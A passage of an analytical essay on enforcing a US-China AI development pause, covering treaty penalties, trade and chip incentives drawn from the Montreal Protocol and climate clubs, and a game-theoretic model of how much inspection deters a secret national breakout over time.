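With a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation, any penalty from 2 to 30 satisfies both conditions. At 30 per cent, no penalty does, because one large enough to deter cheating would also keep honest states from joining. If the chance of catching a cheat rises to 80 per cent, some penalties satisfy both conditions even with false accusations still at 30 per cent. With these payoffs, some penalty will work as long as the chance of a false accusation (*f*) is no more than about 68 per cent of the chance of catching a cheat (*d*).

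Even a penalty that meets both conditions can be needlessly harsh. When *f* is 5 per cent, an honest state can expect 2.4 under a penalty of 2 but only 1.5 under a penalty of 20, which removes two thirds of what it gained by avoiding a race. The best penalty is therefore near the bottom of the range, with some margin in case the other side values a breakout more than it seems to.

A mild penalty may not deter cheating. If losing chips and trade amounted to a penalty of only 1, inspectors would need a 75 per cent chance of catching a cheating state in time, assuming the same 5 per cent chance of a false accusation. But a state that expected a penalty to lead to a war, with a loss of 100, would sign only if the chance of a false accusation was at most 1.5 per cent. MAIM avoids this limit in one sense, because a state cannot escape the threat of sabotage by refusing to sign. Trade measures against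 non-members can have a similar effect.

A treaty can also reduce the harm from false accusations by making penalties reversible. Suppose inspectors have a 40 per cent chance of catching a cheat and a 30 per cent chance of accusing an honest state, as in the third row of the table. If an honest state recovers 80 per cent of its loss once inspectors clear it, and a cheat recovers nothing, any penalty from about 2.1 to 25 will work. A supplier can resume chip deliveries and make up the missing ones, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The accused state would still have to let inspectors look closely enough to clear it.

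## The case for rewards, market access and shared standards

Stopping chip deliveries hurts a country only if it was already getting chips. Several proposals therefore start by rewarding states that join an AI agreement with chips, access to models or entry to each other's markets, which they would lose by leaving or cheating. Most of the theory behind this comes from environmental treaties, whose negotiators had to persuade dozens of countries they could not compel.

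### Why large coalitions fall apart

A country that stays out of a pollution treaty gets the cleaner air without paying for it, which economists call free riding. Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, illustrates this with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that any country removes is worth 10 to each of the ten, and removing *q* units costs a country 0.125*q*². A country acting alone stops at 40 units, because the next one would cost it more than 10. Treaty members also count the benefit to each other, so each removes 80 units if there are two members, 120 if there are three, and so on.

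| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

When the treaty has two members, a third country gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, and Barrett assumes it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. Full membership is also unstable, because the first country to leave would raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. The treaty ends up with three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

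Higher stakes do not help. In this model, a treaty with *k* members can keep them only if

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0

which rules out more than three members, however valuable clean air is. If each unit removed were worth 20 instead of 10, full cooperation would gain the world four times as much, and the treaty would still have three members. If only three countries shared the problem, they would capture the whole gain. A hundred countries would get about 0.1 per cent of it.

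When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by removing less pollution themselves. The threat is credible because doing so is in their interest, but it is too mild to hold a large treaty together. Other assumptions about costs and benefits produce anything from no members to full membership, though with many countries a large treaty forms only where cooperation adds little. Barrett reached a similar conclusion in 1994 with a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate after a breach, so nobody believes a threat to punish forever. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he adds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because those cases need severe penalties, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

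In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus takes the same lesson from Barrett's 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. By his summary, very few treaties get countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and the successful ones include penalties in other areas, such as trade restrictions.

Free riding is probably not what prevents an agreement between the United States and China. In Barrett's model, when there are only two countries, both sign, and Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 US-China climate agreement may have been a small coalition of this kind. But the model assumes that members keep their promises, and the main doubt about an AI agreement is whether they would. It also assumes that harm builds up gradually, unlike the catastrophic thresholds that Barrett later studied in experiments. Free riding matters more for third countries.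 If the two leading countries paused, every other country would be safer without doing anything, and any country with AI ambitions could use the time to catch up.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which destroy the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken over the members' customers. The treaty therefore banned trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because without it production would have moved to non-members, a problem known as leakage. According to Barrett, the threat was enough and members never had to carry it out.

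Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, so early members did not have to give up CFCs while most of the market kept using them. From 1990, rich countries also paid into a fund that covered developing countries' compliance costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries had easier limits at first but eventually had to make the same cuts.

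A small example shows how the trade ban, the threshold and the fund worked together. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty, joining costs each of them a net 10, and each member that refuses to trade with an outsider costs the outsider 2. With three other members, staying out costs 6, so a country stays out. With six others, it costs 12, so the country joins. Either nobody joins or everybody does, as in a stag hunt. A threshold of seven members helps countries reach the better outcome because none of them bears the cost of joining until enough others have ratified to make it worthwhile. A poorer country for which joining costs 20 would refuse even if the other nine joined, since staying out would cost it only 18, but a payment of 3 from the fund would then bring it in.

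The threshold could not have done this alone. The Kyoto Protocol also needed enough ratifications before it took effect, but it had no comparable trade penalty, and Barrett finds that the ratification requirement did little to change countries' behavior.

Barrett argues that a treaty that can make countries join will also make them comply. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a punishment large enough to deter that will also deter smaller breaches. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other members successfully used hints of trade restrictions to change its course. This holds only if the other members notice the breach. A state with a secret AI project could collect both the rewards of membership and the gains from racing, so making it want to join would not be enough to make it comply.

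### What AI shares with ozone

As with CFCs, a few suppliers make advanced AI chips and can refuse to sell them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Leakage could also make the threat of exclusion credible. If strict rules drove AI companies to a country with lax ones, the countries they left would have a selfish reason to cut that country off.

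The differences between CFCs and AI are more serious. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them. Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence to sell. A country that kept making CFCs might have won some refrigerator sales, whereas one that kept developing superintelligence might gain a military advantage over everyone else. Customs officers also cannot keep out a trained model, because it is a file that anyone can copy once it leaks.

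Trade bans are also harder to apply when they cover how a product was made. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol planned to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. Experts judged this unworkable, and the ban never came into force. An AI treaty that tried to exclude goods made with the help of unsafe AI would face the same problem on a much larger scale, since almost any company might use AI for its designs, accounts or customer service.

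### Climate clubs

In the climate club Nordhaus proposes, members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members, so they don't need to trace how goods are made. Small tariffs tend to benefit the country that imposes them, at the exporter's expense, so members would want to impose them.

In one example, the club's carbon price is $25 a ton and all the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, the United States would gain $44.1 billion by joining, partly by avoiding the tariff and partly by collecting tariffs from countries still outside the club.

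Nordhaus tested tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price.

| Minimum carbon price | Result |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 a ton | A tariff of 3 per cent captures all the gains from cooperation |
| $50 a ton | A tariff of 5 per cent captures nearly all of them |
| $100 a ton | Some regions stay out even at 10 per cent |

When a climate club asks for a carbon price of $100 a ton, many regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions that much. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is then lower than when the club asks for $50. A club that asks for too much gets fewer members, which leaves fewer to impose the penalty.

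An AI club would face the same trade-off. A modest tariff might persuade a government to report AI incidents or test its companies' models, but it would not persuade one to give up a technology it expected to decide the balance of power.

The model also assumes that non-members never retaliate. Nordhaus wants governments to amend trade law to permit these tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a country strong enough to ignore the club could presumably ignore the amendment too. Barrett warns that harsh trade restrictions might start a trade war, especially if the targeted countries considered the agreement unfair.

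### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes tying market access to AI safety standards. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforced them. Those regulators would oversee individual companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn company secrets. Certified countries would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

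Sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave them to the others. To prevent this, Trager and colleagues suggested that a country should have to enforce the trade rules to keep its own certificate. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing access to the other members' markets, so only a group of countries acting together could stop the sanctions.

The proposal by Trager and colleagues covered only civilian AI. They expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought military arms control would take longer. That was a reasonable place to start, but a government determined to win the race could move its most advanced project into a military programme, where the certificate would not apply.

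Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would lead to agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Britain, South Korea and France later hosted summits, and several governments set up AI safety institutes to test models. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. Governments did not create a body to certify countries.

Scholefield and colleagues compare the proposal to the European Union's AI Act, a domestic law that bars AI systems that break its rules from the EU market. The Act needs no foreign government's consent, and it gives any company that wants European customers a reason to comply. It has less influence over a company that trains a model for its own research or its own government and never offers it in Europe.

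### Chips and models in exchange for safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers another precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on this bargain for AI. Under its proposal, countries that committed serious or repeated violations could face export controls and lose access to shared computing.

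*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for the United States and its allies to jointly buy a world-leading computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. Members could either send requests to the hosted model through an API or receive its weights and run it themselves. The plan would give allies a reason to cooperate with Washington, but Beijing might see it as a coalition formed to win the race.

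*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. The most important questions for an agreement between rivals are whether the giver can withdraw the reward and whether the reward would help the other side race to develop AI.

| Reward | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could it help the recipient race? |
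|---|---|---|
| Chips | Only by stopping future deliveries | Yes, directly |
| Access through an API | Yes, at once | Yes, if the model is good at AI research |
| Model weights | No | Yes, as a starting point for further training |
| Money | Only by stopping future payments | Yes, if the recipient spends it on AI |

API access looks like the best reward for keeping a country in an agreement, because the provider can end it the day inspectors find a violation. For the same reason, it may be the least attractive reward to a country that does not want to depend on a foreign government. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones.

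A reward also has to be something a country could not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly by themselves. A government has less reason to accept inspections in return for access if its citizens can already subscribe to a leading model or download a free one that is nearly as good.

More recent proposals place more emphasis on fairness. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, worry that billions of people, especially in poorer countries, may miss out on AI's benefits. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for an international consensus on managing computing power, data, algorithms and chips, to prevent misuse and make access fairer. Fairness also has a practical use. Barrett thinks the Montreal fund helped make the threat of trade sanctions acceptable, because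 it spared poor countries the choice between paying for the cuts and being punished.

Sharing out money can break up a coalition too. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 by cooperating and need a majority to agree on how to divide it. They could take 100 each, but two of them could instead agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then offer one of those two a better deal, and so on, so no division is stable. A carbon price avoids this problem because every member accepts the same price. An AI agreement with a single safety standard would have the same advantage over one in which each country negotiated its own package of chips and payments.

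### A treaty that restricts only dangerous models

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers could still exceed this threshold, but national AI safety institutes would examine each such model during training, and governments would have to pause its development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. Auditors would check the developer's security and safety procedures, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China to take part.

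Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives for joining. They cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement.

The treaty requires little of governments until a model fails its tests, so they should find it easier to sign than a halt. But they may not comply if a pause is ordered. Suppose that a state loses 0.1 from audits, would lose 1 from a pause, and sees a 20 per cent chance of having to pause. Its expected loss from joining is 0.3, so it signs in return for trade benefits worth 0.5. If the institutes then order a pause, the state loses 1 by obeying but only the 0.5 in trade benefits by refusing. The participation condition therefore holds at signing, but the compliance condition fails when the treaty is most needed, unless the failed test has itself frightened the government.

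National institutes might also hesitate to fail their own country's best model. Scholefield and colleagues expect that foreign institutes would often lack the access and security clearance to run the most sensitive tests, so each country would have to accept the other's results. Even an honest institute could not give a firm answer, since the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

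### When a standard enforces itself

Some standards need no added reward because countries benefit simply from using the same one. Suppose two governments want to exchange reports of AI incidents. If they use the same format, the reports are worth 3 to each of them, and if they use different formats, only 1. They may argue about whose format to adopt, but once they share one, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody needs to police it. Economists call this a coordination game. International standards bodies do much of their work on problems of this kind, such as agreeing on common terms so that a test result in one country means the same in another.

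A safety standard that slows development is different, because a government can gain by skipping it however widely others follow it. In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and breakout 3.2. If restraint means spending several months testing each new model before training a larger one, a government that skips the tests gains 0.7. Now suppose that meeting the standard also opens the other country's market, which is worth 1. Complying is then worth 3.5, more than the 3.2 from skipping the tests openly. Skipping them secretly is worth 4.2, because the government keeps its market access.

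Market access can support a costly standard when buyers can see whether a product meets it. An airline has to satisfy foreign authorities before its planes can land abroad, and the authorities can inspect the planes. But the authorities cannot tell from a finished AI model whether its developer is training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

An agreement can combine rules that both sides want to follow with rules that each is tempted to break. Two governments may gain from using the same form for incident reports, yet each may prefer not to fill it in after an embarrassing incident. Barrett recommended separate climate treaties for different gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement, because a single treaty is only as strong as the part that is hardest to enforce. By the same reasoning, the United States and China could adopt common reporting formats and testing methods now,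 before they know how to enforce a limit on training.

### Rewards between rivals

A payment from one rival to the other mostly moves the temptation to cheat from the recipient to the payer. In the running example, each state gains 0.7 by breaking out. Suppose the United States pays China 0.8 for as long as both comply. China now gets 3.3 by complying, which is more than the 3.2 it would get by breaking out. But the United States gets only 1.7 by complying, so it would gain 1.5 by breaking out, more than twice as much as before. Barrett describes a similar shift in the Montreal Protocol, where the problem was at first getting rich countries to cut their own emissions and, with the fund, became getting them to pay for cuts in poor countries.

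Trade can do better because both sides gain from it. If chips, market access and joint research were worth a net 0.8 to each state, both would get 3.3 by complying. This assumes that a state that cheats loses the benefits at once. If it had an even chance of keeping them, they would have to be worth 1.4 to each state to deter cheating.

Rewards are much harder to use between rivals. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing can spread dangerous capabilities and intensify competition, and a government may object just because its rival is getting stronger. In the security formula of Catalini and colleagues, each state subtracts *ψ* times its rival's payoff from its own. At *ψ* = 0.5, the trade benefits would have to be worth 3.3 to each state instead of 0.7, even with immediate detection. At *ψ* = 1, no amount would be enough, because each side's gain would cancel out the other's.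 Rewards that do not help a rival build frontier AI, such as lower tariffs on ordinary goods, should cause less alarm than chips.

Great powers can also resist exclusion. They have large markets of their own and can retaliate, and either the United States or China could form a rival club with its own suppliers and standards. President Bush did give way to the threat of European tariffs in 2003, but that dispute was only about steel. Scholefield and colleagues write that trade rules would give other states a powerful incentive to sign if the United States and China had adopted them. The incentive is much weaker until the two agree, since a country that one of them excludes can turn to the other. Market access therefore seems better suited to extending a US-China agreement to other states than to bringing one about.

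American export controls have already used up part of the leverage, because a country cannot threaten to stop selling chips it already refuses to sell. Suppose full access to foreign chips would be worth 1 to China and existing controls deny it 0.6 of that. Threatening to cut off the rest puts only 0.4 at risk, less than the 0.7 China would gain from a breakout in the running example. If Washington offered to lift the controls as part of an agreement, China would have the full 1 to lose.

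Lifting the controls could thus become a reward, as in MIRI's draft treaty. But the United States would have to supply its rival with chips first and rely on inspectors to ensure that China did not misuse them. China would have to believe that Washington would not restore the controls over an unrelated dispute. The offer also loses value as China's own chips improve, so the United States could have less to bargain with if it waits.

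## How much monitoring deters cheating, and for how long

Threats to stop chip deliveries or impose sanctions deter cheating only if inspectors find the breach before the breakout succeeds. Gan, whose payoffs supply the running example, calculates how much monitoring this takes and how much two governments would pay for it. Inspections that are fast enough in the first month of a pause can be too slow by the second year, even if both governments have kept every promise.

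### Where the four payoffs come from

In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each government and sole strategic control is worth another 4. The two governments share control equally if both pause or both develop AI, but if only one develops AI, it takes full control. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. In a catastrophe, both governments lose the value of survival and control, and the reductions still apply.

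| Outcome | Chance of avoiding catastrophe × what the government then has − costs | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lone restraint | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a mutual race, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Breaking out adds another 0.7. The extra control is worth 1.6 after allowing for the risk, but the government spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.3 because a catastrophe is more likely.

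### How much monitoring deters, and how much both would buy

The game begins when the leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other government can restart its own work, which leaves both racing. If they find it too late or not at all, the breakout succeeds.

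Let *m* be the average rate at which inspectors would find a secret programme, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that they miss the programme for the whole window is e^−*mw*. If the rival complies, cheating is worth

1.0 + 2.2 × e^−*mw*

because the cheat gets 1.0 even if inspectors catch it, and another 2.2 if they don't. Complying is worth 2.5. Both figures leave out the cost of monitoring, which the government pays either way. Compliance therefore pays when e^−*mw* is no more than 1.5/2.2, or

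*m* ≥ ln[(breakout − mutual race)/(mutual restraint − mutual race)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*

At the start of Gan's pause the response window is 12 months, so inspectors need a detection rate of about 0.032 a month to deter a secret programme. At that rate, the programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it, and inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window. This is enough because a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it, so roughly one chance in three of getting caught cancels out the gain.

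The governments also have to be willing to pay. Each unit of *m* costs each of them 27, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so

*m* ≤ (mutual restraint − mutual race)/27 = 0.056

Any level of monitoring between 0.032 and 0.056 satisfies both the compliance and participation conditions. Both governments prefer the lowest level, which lowers the agreement's value to each of them by 0.86, to 1.64.

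A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. Cutting that to 50 per cent would take 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either side would pay for. Cutting it to 10 per cent would cost 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. In this example, the agreement is worth enough to justify monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, but not monitoring that makes it likely to fail.

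### The threat to resume development

Detecting a secret programme hurts the cheating government only if the other government then resumes its own development, which it will do only if a mutual race is better for it than continuing to wait. In the example, racing is worth 1.0 to that government and waiting is worth 0.6. Restarting wins back half of the strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but it adds 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 in expected loss because catastrophe is more likely when both advance.

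If the compliant government thought that a race between two programmes had more than a 53 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of 40 per cent, it would rather lose the race than join it. Its rival could work this out, so no amount of inspection would deter cheating. A government that wants a pause because it fears catastrophe may therefore be unable to enforce it by threatening to race, and would need another penalty, such as sabotage or an end to chip deliveries.

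Even a willing government has to act on the finding quickly. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. The assessment treated gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered and having timely countermeasures as separate tasks. An AI agreement could fail at any of them. For example, inspectors might spot unusual activity in a data centre, and officials might then spend three months arguing about whether it was a training run.

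### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's response window is the time a secretly advancing follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would take around a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan draws on these estimates to set the lead at six months and the catch-up time at 12, which is longer because a follower has less and less to copy once the leader stops.

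During the pause, both countries freeze their models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. Each country's research capacity therefore doubles every year, even while it goes unused. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 faces the same gap as on the first day, but its own research is four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls by about half rather than three quarters, because extra chips do not help it absorb the leader's ideas any faster.

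| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires inspectors to work faster, which costs more. The highest rate both governments will pay for is 0.056 findings a month, which deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's window falls to this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race, at 1.0 each, than pay for the inspections.

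A fixed deadline for detection becomes too long in the same way. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any secret programme within a year. A follower that starts one in month 12 catches up 8.61 months later. Inspectors who find it after ten months have met the deadline, but the follower is already ahead.

Nuclear inspectors use a comparable measure called "conversion time", which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as the time it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency may accept slower detection in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. Under an AI pause, by contrast, detection would have to get faster as computing power grew, however well both sides had behaved.

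### What changes the date

Gan recalculates the last month in which both governments would still support the agreement after changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month of support |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
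| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has the leader's computing power | Never supported |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The cost of monitoring has one of the largest effects. Halving it cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until too little of Gan's planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's window on the first day, so the two governments never sign.

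Each month the leader takes to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. This gives both governments a reason to keep their research teams together and their training software ready, but the same preparations would help a government that wanted to cheat.

Safety research can extend the agreement by making compliance more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In a separate simulation, when the follower matches the leader's safety research, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. The same proportional cut lowers the risk in the agreement game from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting and both governments are willing to spend slightly more on monitoring, so the critical window falls to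 5.44 months.

That small improvement extends the agreement by more than six months. Inspectors would have to check the safety research as well as the pause, but in Gan's example the agreement still lasts longer than before unless the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

A government can also lengthen the window by protecting its research. If the leader's ideas spread half as fast, the follower's catch-up time at the start of the pause rises from 12 to 14.9 months.

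### Rivals that are nearly equal

Without the leader's ideas, the follower in Gan's model does only as much research as the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its own computing power. China may be a stronger rival than this follower, and a follower that depends less on copying catches up sooner.

If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either government would buy. If monitoring cost half as much, they would sign, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

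When neither country is ahead, any secret progress immediately gives the cheating country a lead, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how large a lead would decide the contest. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress were decisive, the two governments would never sign. A pause lasts 12.4 months if the decisive lead is 12 months, and 22.8 months if it is 18. Near-equal rivals therefore need to know whether a short lead would be decisive, which may be harder to establish than who is ahead.

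Support for the agreement lasts longer when the rivals are equally strong. If the leader expects to end up with 55 per cent of strategic control under either a mutual pause or a mutual race, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat. Support then ends after 10.8 months, compared with 18.9 months between equals. At 60 per cent, it ends after 2.9 months. An American government that insisted on keeping a large advantage could therefore shorten the agreement.

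### How far to trust the dates

Gan says the dates depend on the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Breakout is valued at 3.2, and if it were worth more than about 3.9, the governments would not sign even on the first day. If it were worth less than mutual restraint, the game would be a stag hunt and neither side would need deterring.

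Assumptions about technology also matter, though the length of an all-out race has little effect. Gan first assumes that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Doubling that to 36 months moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples every year, but it may be growing more slowly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025. By the time support ends in the main example, each country has about nine times its initial computing power. Reaching that level takes 19 months at Gan's rate, but would take 24 months if computing power tripled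 every year.

Inspectors in the model never accuse an honest government. Suppose instead that, while both sides are complying, there is a 10 per cent chance of a false finding that restarts the race. Compliance is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and inspectors need a 39 per cent chance of catching a real cheat. The governments also have less reason to pay for monitoring, because a false finding may end the agreement. The critical window rises to almost ten months, and support ends around month 8. More intensive monitoring might also produce more false alarms, which would end the agreement even sooner.

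The main example fixes the response window at 12 months for a breakout by the leader, even though the leader is also accumulating chips. If 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, its breakout becomes the greater danger as the pause goes on, and support ends in month 12.4. If the leader needs 18 months of such progress, support still ends in month 18.9. China would therefore want to know how quickly the United States could break out, and the United States would want to know the same about China.

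Gan also counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen models, which may overstate the danger. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the frozen models, but the leader restarts and is still the first to surpass human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower would gain nothing from this breakout. Gan's dates apply when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it for a cyberattack or a military advantage before its rival recovered.

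The game omits some factors that would shorten the agreement and others that would lengthen it. The monitoring cost of 27 covers resources but not the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. A government that cares more about early gains than later losses would also be harder to deter. But the game covers only one period of the pause, and two governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

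Monitoring also doesn't guarantee that the governments will cooperate, because a mutual race remains an equilibrium. With 0.032 findings a month, a government that is certain of its rival's compliance is indifferent between complying and cheating, so the slightest doubt makes cheating the better choice. With more inspections, the agreement can withstand more doubt. At 0.045 findings a month, a government would comply if it were at least 52 per cent sure that its rival would. At 0.056, the figure falls to 36 per cent, but the cost of monitoring cancels out the governments' gains from the agreement. The minimum monitoring that deters cheating in theory is therefore probably too little for two governments that distrust each other.

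### What this means for a five-year pause

In Plan A, the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. Under Gan's starting assumptions, both governments would stop supporting the pause less than a third of the way through. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, the follower's window near the end would be only about 1.2 months. Deterrence would then need ten times as much monitoring as on the first day, and both governments would pay for it only if each unit cost about a sixth as much as in the example. If the leader's window also shrank, each unit might have to cost a twelfth as much.

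Gan holds the cost of inspection constant, but it could fall faster than the window shrinks. The two countries in Plan A have six years before the pause to build inspection systems, and AI could help inspectors read records and spot unusual activity.

Other features of Plan A would make the window shorter. AI companies publish their research, so by 2035 the two countries may be close to equal. The countries also pause with AI at the level of top human experts, whereas Gan's example freezes it once it can automate software engineering. In Gan's calibration, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the expert level, so a cheater in 2035 would begin with much better tools.

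Plan A also deliberately lets computing power grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that this is the safest way to keep making progress, because a new algorithm can leak to a secret project, whereas inspectors can guard chips. More chips also let companies use safer methods that need more computing power. The drawback is a larger compute overhang, which the researcher Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", according to *Plan A*, a post suggesting further work on the scenario.

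*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that danger and explains how governments could carry out Plan A's threat to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres before its rival could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller, agreed stocks of chips in storage. A government that openly broke the deal would therefore lose most of the chips it had added since signing, but a secret programme could still use those chips inside a data centre that inspectors believed was complying.

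How much computing power a cheat could secretly use therefore matters a great deal. In Gan's model, the follower secretly restarts its entire research programme. Plan A's median estimate of what a well-run Chinese project could divert is much smaller, at about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. If a follower could hide only a fiftieth of its chips, its own research would be about a seventh as fast, and in a version of Gan's model without computing growth it would take about 25 months to catch up instead of 12. Counting chips and watching large data centres could thus do more to support a long pause than trying to find every secret programme sooner. Even so, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at around 20 per cent, and the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50 per cent.

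Governments could instead stop the window from shrinking. In Gan's model, catch-up time would stay the same as long as neither country added chips. MIRI's draft treaty would allow such limits on chip production and would also ban research into better algorithms.

*AI breakout time* (2026) proposes that the treaty set a minimum time that any developer would need to reach dangerous AI. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. An AI pause could keep every developer two to three years away from AI that fully automates its own research or can carry out a biological attack. The aim is to have at least one year to respond, and the extra time leaves a margin for error because progress in AI is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. If someone published a better algorithm or released a powerful model, the authority overseeing the pause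 would reduce the number of chips each developer could hold or order the deletion of the most capable permitted models.

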